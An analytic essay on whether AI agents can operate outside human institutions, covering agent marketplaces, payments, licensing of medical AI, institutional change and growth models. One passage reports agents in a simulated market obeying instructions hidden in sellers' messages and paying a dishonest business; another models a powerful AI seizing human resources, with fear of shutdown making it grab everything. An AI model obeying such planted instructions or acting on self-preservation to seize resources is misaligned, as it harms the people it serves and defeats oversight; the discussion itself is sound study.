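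People also have reasons to hide what they would accept. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at some amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows the other's figure. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, even the best bargaining rules let them trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. About 16 percent of the possible gains are lost, and agents that negotiate faster would not recover them. Shahidi and colleagues themselves expect new problems, such as agents flooding markets with messages, and leave the overall effect open.

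In an early experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let AI agents trade their belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In comparison runs, people represented by a weaker model got worse terms but did not seem to notice. The agents could clearly bargain, but the experiment hardly tested how deals would be enforced, because the traders were colleagues exchanging items worth about $22 on average.

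*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which 100 agents bought on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses such as restaurants. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome. But the buyers tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better one. Some models also followed instructions hidden in sellers' messages and sent all their payments to a dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Newer models may do better, but if buyers don't compare offers, competition puts little pressure on sellers to improve them.

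### Payments and contracts that software can read

An AI agent buying one page of data for a cent can't wait for an invoice. The payment standard x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a website reply to an agent's request with a price, which the agent can pay at once. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, adds signed records of what the user allowed the agent to buy. A smart contract is a program that goes further by holding money and releasing it when certain conditions are met.

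These systems work best when a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a file. A program can't check whether a turbine arrived in working order, so it has to rely on someone's report.

Deposits are also an expensive replacement for courts. Suppose a customer deposits $1 billion as security for a ten-year contract with a power company. If that money could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, the deposit costs $80 million a year. A court costs almost nothing in a year when nobody breaks the contract.

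The money AI agents use usually depends on banks. Agents often pay with stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for dollars. In March 2023 the issuer of the stablecoin USDC revealed that it had $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The token fell below 90 cents and recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

People have also overruled the software when it produced a result they disliked. The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts, raised about $150 million in 2016, and an attacker used a flaw in its code to drain about a third of the money. Most users of the Ethereum network then adopted new software that reversed the theft.

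Agents might also need different contracts from the ones people use. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argues that human institutions assume a supplier is one lasting person who has the skill, does the work, owes the duty and receives the pay. When an agent can be copied, these four things need not belong to the same supplier. In Gurney's simulation, 8 customers posted 64 route-planning tasks for 16 agents and 16 exact copies of their planning skill, under three rules.

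| What a copy counts as | Who owns the copied skill | Who gets paid | Economic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | The original agent | The original agent | 24 |
| A successor that shares the original's duties | The copy | Whichever of them does the task | 40 |

The agents did the same work in the same time under all three rules, so only the rules determined who was owed money. This supports Gurney's claim that copying does not require one particular kind of institution. But every task succeeded and customers had set aside the payment beforehand, so nobody had to decide what a copy owes when the original fails. The simulated institutions also had no contact with outside law, and Gurney leaves open which outside institutions must recognize an agent's position before its claims have any force.

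### Moving to a willing country

Shipowners have long registered ships in Panama or Liberia to get lighter rules, and AI companies could likewise register where the rules are lighter. Quinn notes that some American states already recognize businesses governed by blockchain software. Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would exempt many of their records from public disclosure.

A company that needs only a registration can move in a day, but a data center needs land, power and chips. The United Arab Emirates can offer land and power quickly, but it has had to wait for American export licences for the most advanced chips. Rules can also depend on where the users are, as with the European Union's AI Act, which can apply to a system run abroad if people in the EU use its output.

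A welcoming government can also reverse its policy. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let investors set up zones with many of their own rules, and a company called Próspera built one on the island of Roatán. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The developer has turned to another human institution, an international tribunal, where it is claiming almost $11 billion.

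### Would a superintelligence respect property?

So far the agents have been weak enough for people to punish them or switch them off. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would happen if they were too powerful for that. The paper draws on economists' work on bandits and kings. It assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants as many resources as possible, such as zinc for making paperclips.

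In the first case, people can still punish the AI, and it trades rather than steals if they are willing to. They will be willing only when the theft hurts them more than punishing the AI would. For example, if switching off an AI that runs the payment system would cost $50 billion, a $1 billion theft may go unpunished. This protection therefore weakens as people rely more on AI.

Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If several such AIs control different areas, people can leave the one that takes the most, so each has a reason to take less. If one AI controls everything, it may still tax people instead of taking all they have, because people who lose everything stop producing. The cereal farmers' ruler had the same reason to leave them enough to plant again.

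Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, s what it gets each year afterward, T what it gets each year from taxes, and d how much it values each year relative to the year before. It prefers taxes when

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI can either seize 100 from people now and 10 in each later period, or tax them 40 every period. It will choose to tax them as long as it values a payoff next period at least 0.67 times as much as the same payoff now. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it doesn't have to die, and warns that deliberately making AI short-sighted could backfire.

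In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so people produce just enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson concludes that complete plunder requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient.

The formula is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on s being small. Suppose the AI can take over the mines and earn 45 a year with its own robots. If d is 0.9, taxes are worth 400 to it, while taking everything is worth 505. A more patient AI would have a stronger reason to take everything, so patience no longer protects anyone from that.

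Thompson answers that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that mines better than people might leave mining to them and spend its own time on something more valuable. But people also use land and energy. If a person produces 10 units for the AI on land where robots could produce 15, the AI gains by taking the land. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

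Long life does not guarantee patience, either. A king who feared losing his throne had little reason to repay his debts, and an AI that feared shutdown or a stronger rival would be in the same position. If it had a 60 percent chance of staying in control each year, a d of 0.9 would fall to 0.54, and the AI would take everything even in the original example. This danger would be greatest while people could still hope to regain control.

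Paying in advance has a limitation too. People can refuse to mine new zinc, but they can't withhold factories, land and data centers that already exist. The model also assumes that the AI can't take back its payment when it collects the zinc.

Even where Thompson's argument works, the AI usually doesn't respect property. It takes part of what people produce every year because it gains more that way than by taking everything. Thompson suggests that it might bind itself to fixed taxes to encourage people to produce more, as some rulers did. But parliaments and rivals could punish those rulers, and by assumption nobody could punish this AI.

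### What each route still rests on

| Route | Human institutions it still needs |
|---|---|
| One company | Ownership of chips and models, supply contracts, permits and paying customers |
| Reputation | A record that ties each agent to an owner |
| Software payments and contracts | Banks behind the money, and courts for goods that software can't check |
| A willing country | That government's promises, foreign chip licences and access to foreign customers |

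All of them also need electricity and protection from theft. A café can get power by filling in a form, because the utility loses little if the café doesn't pay. A utility that builds lines and generators for a data center has to recover the cost over many years, so it wants a customer it can sue. A company can hire its own guards, but the guards rely on the police if a larger group attacks.

AI research inside one company can speed up more than any other activity before it has to wait for outsiders. Trade in software and data could follow, because computers can check many of the goods and the parties lose little if a deal fails. Mines, power stations and factories would depend on human institutions the longest. AI systems that could build their own power stations and guard their own data centers would need those institutions much less, but they would also be much harder for people to punish.

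## How fast institutions change

If construction of mines, power stations and factories has to wait for courts, permits and inspectors, the speed of a takeoff could depend on how quickly people can change those institutions. Some rules have changed within months, while some customs have hardly changed in a thousand years.

### Customs, laws, contracts and prices

Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, divides economic life into four levels and estimates how long each takes to change. Each level limits what people can do at the level below it.

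| Level | What it includes | Time to change |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | Norms, traditions, religion | Centuries or millennia |
| Formal rules | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries |
| Governance | How firms organize work and contracts | A year to a decade |
| Everyday decisions | Prices, wages, quantities | Continuously |

Williamson suspects that customs last partly because nobody designed them and partly because other customs and laws depend on them. Firms usually reconsider how they are organized when a contract expires or equipment wears out.

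These times are rough guesses, and the second level combines things that change at very different speeds. A constitution can last for centuries, but a legislature can pass an ordinary law in a few weeks. Roland argues in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* that political rules can change almost overnight because a central authority can replace them. Culture changes slowly because nobody can change it by decree, though Roland allows for exceptions, such as how quickly people stopped tolerating cigarettes. Law falls in between, because a government can repeal a single law quickly, but a legal system works only if people accept it and expect others to obey it.

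Roland compares institutional change to an earthquake. Beliefs shift a little every year while political rules stay the same, and the mismatch grows until the rules change suddenly. For example, ideas about equality and human rights spread through Europe before absolute monarchies fell. Chinese peasants also overthrew governments, but they usually just installed a better emperor, because they had no concept of a different kind of government.

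The analogy explains why reform often comes in bursts, but it is hard to test because, after any revolution, a historian can find some belief that had been changing beforehand. Roland does not attempt a real test, which would require measuring the pressure first and then predicting which governments would fall.

Williamson thinks broad reform usually has to wait for a crisis, such as a civil war, a military occupation or a financial collapse. Even then, he warns, reform often fails. Without a crisis, it can take generations. In 2000 he described the European Union as still in its early stages after fifty years.

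### Fast and slow reforms

Parliament passed Britain's first effective factory law 48 years after Edmund Cartwright patented his first power loom in 1785. Acts of 1802 and 1819 had limited children's working hours in some mills, but nobody enforced them properly. The 1833 act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and created paid inspectors.

The 48-year delay partly reflects the choice of starting date. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with about 100,000 in 1833, so the law came roughly twenty years after the looms began to spread. But many of the children worked in spinning mills, and the delay was 62 years if measured from 1771, when Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill.

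Japan changed much faster. American naval officers arrived with warships in 1853 and demanded that the country open its ports, and in 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun's government. The new rulers abolished the feudal domains in 1871, ordered a national school system in 1872, and introduced conscription and a modern land tax in 1873. In 1876 they replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with government bonds that were worth less. A samurai army rebelled the next year and lost. Japan had a constitution by 1889, 21 years after the old government fell.

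In China, farmers worked in collectives until 1978, when some villages began dividing the land among households. By the end of 1983, nearly all farm households worked their own plots under contract. Roland points out that provinces tried this system before the national government adopted it, and that China later tested special economic zones and privatization the same way. Formal law changed much more slowly, and the constitution did not declare private property inviolable until 2004.

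The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 86,000 in 1943. The government paid for many of the new factories and guaranteed to buy what they made, and in February 1942 it stopped civilian car production. It did this without changing the basic law of property or contract, and it lifted most of the controls soon after the war. This case is better evidence of how fast a government can redirect an economy than of how fast permanent institutions can change.

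Japan and the United States faced a foreign threat, while China's leaders were responding mainly to poverty and the damage of the Cultural Revolution. All three countries also had models to copy. Japan drew on European law and armies, China could see richer neighbors such as Hong Kong and Singapore, and American officials remembered how they had mobilized for the First World War.

Japan's borrowing fits poorly with Roland's expectation that imported institutions will fail where the culture is different. His examples are the European institutions that colonizers brought to India and Africa. The Japanese chose what to import and adapted it themselves, which may be why borrowing worked better in Japan.

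The governments could also impose losses on powerful groups, as Japan did on the samurai. China's early reforms needed less of this. Farmers still had to sell the state a quota at a fixed price, but they could sell any surplus for more. City residents kept their cheap grain while farmers earned more, so few people had a reason to resist.

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous for being fast. Nineteenth-century China also faced a foreign threat and had Western models to copy, yet its government managed only limited reforms. A threat and a model may help, but they don't guarantee quick reform.

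### How long new technologies took to spread

A new technology often reaches a country decades after its invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average delay of 45 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this research to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years, with very large differences between technologies.

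| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Delays have clearly become shorter, but these figures exaggerate the change. The data end in 2023, so nobody could have observed a delay of more than 14 years for 4G. Solar power and electric vehicles spread slowly despite being fairly recent, perhaps because they were expensive for decades and needed new equipment.

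A new technology can also take decades to spread after it arrives. According to Devine (1983), steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery around 1900. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors supplied 78 percent. Their use grew quickly all along, but it started from almost nothing. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* puts the capacity of electric motors in American industry at about half a million horsepower in 1899 and 4.6 million in 1909, which is growth of about 25 percent a year.

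The economist Paul David argued that factories had to be redesigned before electricity could do much for productivity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same long shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War, as these factories spread. The delay came from Williamson's third level, where firms reorganize as their old buildings and equipment wear out, and not from any need to change the law.

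### How much firms use AI now

AI models reach most countries over the internet almost as soon as they are released, but firms have been slower to use them. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent had by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. On the new question, use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

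Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. On October 19 the Census Bureau changed the wording again because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence", so later figures may not be comparable either.

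The share of people or firms using a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

share = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, b sets the speed and a sets the starting point. The two Census figures from the new question give a b of about 0.5. At that speed, half of American businesses would use AI by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by late 2031. This projection is rough because it uses only two figures, and it assumes every business will eventually use AI. AI would still spread much faster than electric motors did.

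A firm can count as using AI even if it uses it very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

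Other surveys show similarly light use. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Most firms seem to be at the stage of the factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts. These surveys can't show whether law, habit or the limits of the models are holding firms back.

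### Licensing AI in medicine

Medicine is a good field for studying the effect of law because only licensed people may do much of the work. Utah has been quick to make exceptions. In January 2026 it became the first state to let an AI system, run by the company Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor. State officials could allow this because a program for testing AI lets them waive state laws. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board had not expected the launch and asked in April for a halt, but that the state refused.

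In the fall of 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

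Utah's waiver for Nolla is narrow. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and covers only the service the company proposed. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The state also can't waive federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the system needs approval as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

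Starting small limits both the harm and how much officials can learn. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients will be injured. That risk of missing the injury may be acceptable for acne cream, but a state that wanted to license AI for riskier drugs would need many more patients, and it would need years to detect slow-acting harms.

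Delaware moved just as fast in the opposite direction. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code* (2026) bars a "nonhuman entity" from holding a license as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, or using those titles. BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026) dates the first action on the bill to January 8 and the governor's signature to April 23, 105 days later. The House passed the bill unanimously, according to the Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026). The bill's sponsor said it did not ban AI in health care but made clear who was accountable. The American College of Radiology lists related laws in Oregon, Washington and California.

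The Delaware bill was easy to pass because no AI held such a license, so nobody lost one. Repealing it could be harder, since nurses and doctors would then have jobs and incomes to defend. Delaware's more controversial plan for AI-run companies has to wait until at least 2027.

### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union has taken much longer to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal.

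The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Lawmakers passed the postponement in about eight months, while experts were taking much longer to agree on how to test a high-risk system.

### Can institutions keep up?

In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr asks whether institutions will adapt fast enough to new technology. He says that in the past they usually adapted, "but slowly." He compares them to species, which can adapt to a gradual change in their environment but may die out after a sudden one. He is especially worried about political institutions, because social media may make them more polarized.

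Institutions might have to adapt much faster if economic growth accelerates. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year and its government updates a law every 20 years, the economy is 49 percent larger at each update than at the previous one. At 30 percent annual growth, the government would have to update the law every 18 months to keep growth between updates at 49 percent. Many laws don't need updating just because the economy has grown, but laws on taxes, planning and liability for AI probably would.

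Aghion has a similar worry, though he expects much slower growth. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, he estimates that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, and fears that governments, regulators and schools will adapt too slowly for Europe to benefit fully. He admires Denmark, where workers who lose their jobs can receive up to 90 percent of their pay for two years while they retrain. Such payments could also speed up reform, because people who expect compensation have less reason to oppose change.

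### Could AI speed up reform?

AI could also help governments change their rules. It could draft a bill, find the existing laws that conflict with it, and summarize thousands of public comments in a day. Officials could test a new tax on a simulated economy before imposing it. An inspector with AI could check every record a company keeps, whereas the four inspectors appointed under Britain's 1833 Factory Act had to cover thousands of mills. But opponents of a change could use the same tools to file more objections and lawsuits.

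Faster drafting would do little to speed up agreement. American states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in 100 days in 1971. They took 202 years to ratify the Twenty-seventh, which delays congressional pay raises until after an election, even though it is only one sentence long.

Elections also have fixed dates, and Americans choose a new House of Representatives every two years. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will grow about a hundredfold between one House election and the next, and voters would be judging their representatives' decisions about AI systems that had long been replaced.

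Trust also takes time, because people want to see how a system performs before they rely on it. Utah saved time by launching the Doctronic program without first getting its medical board's support, but three months later it was in a public dispute with the doctors whose cooperation it may need.

A legislature can shorten some of these delays by agreeing to changes in advance. Utah's lawmakers authorized the testing program in 2024, so officials could approve Nolla without a new vote. A law could go further and extend an AI's permission automatically whenever its error rate stayed below a set limit. Legislators would still have to agree on the limit, and someone would have to collect honest data on the errors. An expiry date gives the public some protection if the limit or the data turn out to be wrong. Nolla's permission ends on October 5, 2027, unless the state agrees to extend it.

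## How much slow institutions can hold back growth

A law that takes three years to change might delay one power station or slow the whole economy. The damage depends on how much of production needs the activity the law restricts and how easily people can replace it.

### An economy with some restricted activities

Suppose the economy has two kinds of activity. AI can expand the first kind, x, as far as computing and machines allow. Law, consent or trust limits the second kind, z, which might include approving drugs, hearing lawsuits and giving permission to build. Both start at 1, and people initially spend a share s of their money on the restricted kind. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two, output is

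Y = [(1 − s)x^ρ + s·z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let s be 10 percent and σ be 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. If x rises a hundredfold and z stays the same,

Y = 1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1) ≈ 9.2

So output rises about ninefold. Even if x became infinite, output could never exceed 10. For any elasticity below 1, the ceiling is

Y_max = (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ))

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = x^(1 − s)·z^s, and output has no ceiling. The same hundredfold expansion then raises output about 63-fold. The table shows the highest possible output, as a multiple of today's, for other values.

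| Restricted share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 4 | 64 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |

Two people can therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree enormously about growth.

When the restricted share is small, a ceiling mainly shortens the takeoff, and growth can still be explosive for a few years. Suppose AI-run activity grows by 50 percent a year and restricted activity by 2 percent. With an initial restricted share of 10 percent and an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 43 percent in the first year and by more than 30 percent in each of the next three. Growth drops below 10 percent in the tenth year and is about 3 percent by the fifteenth. A large restricted share can prevent the takeoff. If the share starts at 50 percent, output grows by only 21 percent in the first year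 and more slowly after that.

The pressure to change the rules would also grow. Doubling the restricted activity would raise output by only 5 percent at the start, but by 85 percent once AI-run activity has grown a hundredfold. By then, however, people would be spending 92 percent of their money on restricted activities, so anyone licensed to provide them would have much more to lose from reform.

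### How weak are the weak links?

Economists call the activities that limit output "weak links." The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) lists organizational and political change among the possible weak links for AI.

The most detailed estimates come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most of the studies it cites put the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3 to 0.7. The paper treats these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because a firm can also switch a task from workers to machines. It also notes that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income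 that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3 percent. This fits an elasticity below 1, because computers became cheaper faster than businesses found uses for them.

With an elasticity that low, even free and unlimited AI work adds little to GDP. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Half of all paid work accounts for about a third of GDP. If AI did that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth, whereas with an elasticity of 0.75 it would more than triple.

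Jones and Tonetti then simulate automation that spreads gradually through both production and research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 in the model, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, reserving 3 percent of tasks for people forever makes no visible difference for about 75 years, because many other tasks also still need people. A law that requires a human judge may likewise have little effect on growth until AI can do most other work.

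These simulations rest on weak measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

Their weak links are also tasks that machines do badly or expensively, while the restricted share here depends on law and trust. Nobody has measured that share. About a fifth of American workers need a government license for their jobs. If they earn average pay and wages are 60 percent of output, their work accounts for about 12 percent of output. As an estimate of the restricted share, 12 percent could be too high, because AI may do a licensed nurse's paperwork, or too low, because it leaves out factories waiting for permits.

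*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The expected timing of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

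### The case for a slow takeoff

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Faster invention does little to speed up the last step, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool the company Epic built to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test a new system on their own patients first.

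The light use of AI in most firms fits their argument, though unreliable models could also explain it. AI has become much better at long tasks since they wrote. Agents that can rewrite a hospital's software and train its staff would shorten the last step, but not a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond put more weight on government and property rights. He expected AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he struggled to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year even with cheap fusion power. He thought present institutions could not survive even a fraction of that pace. In his view, forecasters who expect growth to overcome regulation are implicitly predicting large violations of property rights and a change of regime.

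An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years, and today's planning systems seem unlikely to approve that much construction. But Hammond doesn't estimate how much growth existing institutions could support. China has grown by 10 percent a year for long periods, although he objects that it started much poorer. Governments can also suspend ordinary rules, as the United States did when it halted civilian car production in 1942. Hammond may be right that explosive growth would require different institutions, but that doesn't mean it won't happen.

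### The case for growth despite restrictions

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, brought the opposite view to wider attention. If AI can replace workers, an economy can build more AI systems, which can produce the means to build still more. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if AI becomes sufficiently advanced.

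Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They accepted that governments could restrict large training runs, keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to withhold training data. But they thought regulation was "unlikely" to block explosive growth, because the restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world. They also expected enforcement to get harder as training became cheaper. By one estimate they cited, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved every nine months.

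They were also more optimistic about bottlenecks. In their calculation, if 10 percent of tasks remain unautomated and the elasticity is 0.5, output can rise a hundredfold, compared with tenfold in the model above. The difference is that they let workers and equipment move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then gets ten times as much input, and the ceiling becomes

Y_max = (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

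The kind of restriction determines which ceiling applies. If the law requires a human doctor, people who have lost other jobs can train as doctors, so the amount of medical care can grow, though training takes years. If the law requires a 90-day public consultation or caps the number of permits, adding people won't shorten the consultation or raise the cap. Laws that reserve work for people should therefore limit growth less than laws that limit how much anyone can do or how quickly.

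Even with this higher ceiling, Erdil and Besiroglu found it plausible that bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks resisted automation and the elasticity were about one third, values they considered unfavorable to such growth. Output could then rise at most eightfold, or about 7 percent a year over thirty years. The range of elasticities they cited, 0.45 to 0.87, is higher than the one Jones and Tonetti use. With a fixed restricted share of 10 percent, the ceiling is about 7 times today's output at the bottom of their range and about 5 million times at the top.

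Trammell and Korinek consider an input that can't grow at all, such as land. If its share is 5 percent and the elasticity is 1, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, full automation would raise growth from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent. If we treat restricted activities like land, a 5 percent share would allow very fast growth. But Trammell and Korinek accept that if the elasticity is below 1, the fixed input will eventually stop output from growing.

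These researchers have since gone in different directions. In 2025 Erdil argued that full automation was probably decades away. The same year, he and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a financial interest in the question. Davidson has concentrated on feedback loops. In a model he and his colleagues published in 2026, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). Cunningham, Althoff, Trammell and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if AI research accelerates.

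### What happens if one country goes ahead

Most laws apply in only one country, so another could allow what its neighbors forbid. Suppose a zone with 1 percent of world output grows by 50 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. The zone catches up after t years, where

0.01 × 1.5^t = 0.99 × 1.03^t

t = ln(99) / ln(1.5/1.03) ≈ 12.2

About a year later, the world economy as a whole would be growing by 30 percent. If the zone grew by only 20 percent a year, it would need 30 years to catch up.

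Shenzhen is the most encouraging precedent. China made it a special economic zone in 1980, with looser rules for trade and foreign investment. By official figures, its economy grew 20.7 percent a year until 2019. The national government noticed its success and opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984. But Shenzhen relied on money from Hong Kong, workers from the rest of China and customers abroad.

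An AI zone would depend on outsiders too. If its imports were worth 30 percent of its output, by the twelfth year it would have to buy more than a quarter of everything the rest of the world produced. A world growing by 3 percent a year could hardly supply that, so the zone would have to make most things itself, starting with chips. The most advanced chip factories need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, has sold commercially. The zone would also need to sell exports to pay for its imports, and foreign rules could delay those sales. If it designed a new drug, for example, each foreign regulator could still insist on its own trials.

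A fast-growing zone would also need peace. Other countries might feel threatened by it and could easily blockade it in its early years. A large country would be in a much stronger position. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and by the same calculation it would overtake the rest of the world in about three years. Competition between the United States and China is therefore a more serious threat to restrictions than an island with permissive laws.

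Competition between countries has often failed to overcome restrictions on technology. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a finished nuclear power station. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. France kept most of its reactors but did not pull far ahead of its neighbors economically. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the EU's strict law on genetically modified organisms, and EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules only in December 2025. Large importers can also influence farmers elsewhere. Zambia refused genetically modified maize during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

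Countries could refuse either technology without losing very much. If electricity makes up 3 percent of an economy's costs and nuclear power would cut its price by a third, a country that bans nuclear power loses about 1 percent of output. Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI would be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements, because AI promised far larger economic gains and a military advantage.

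That comparison works better for military AI than for AI doctors. It also assumes much of what it is meant to prove. A country falls far behind only if its rival is already growing explosively, but the rival has weak links of its own. If these keep the rival's growth to 5 percent a year, other countries can move slowly without falling far behind.

### Fast laboratories in a slower economy

Even if AI research speeds up inside laboratories, the rest of the economy may not follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help improve AI from broad abilities that raise economic output. An AI might become very good at making AI training more efficient but remain poor at running a building site.

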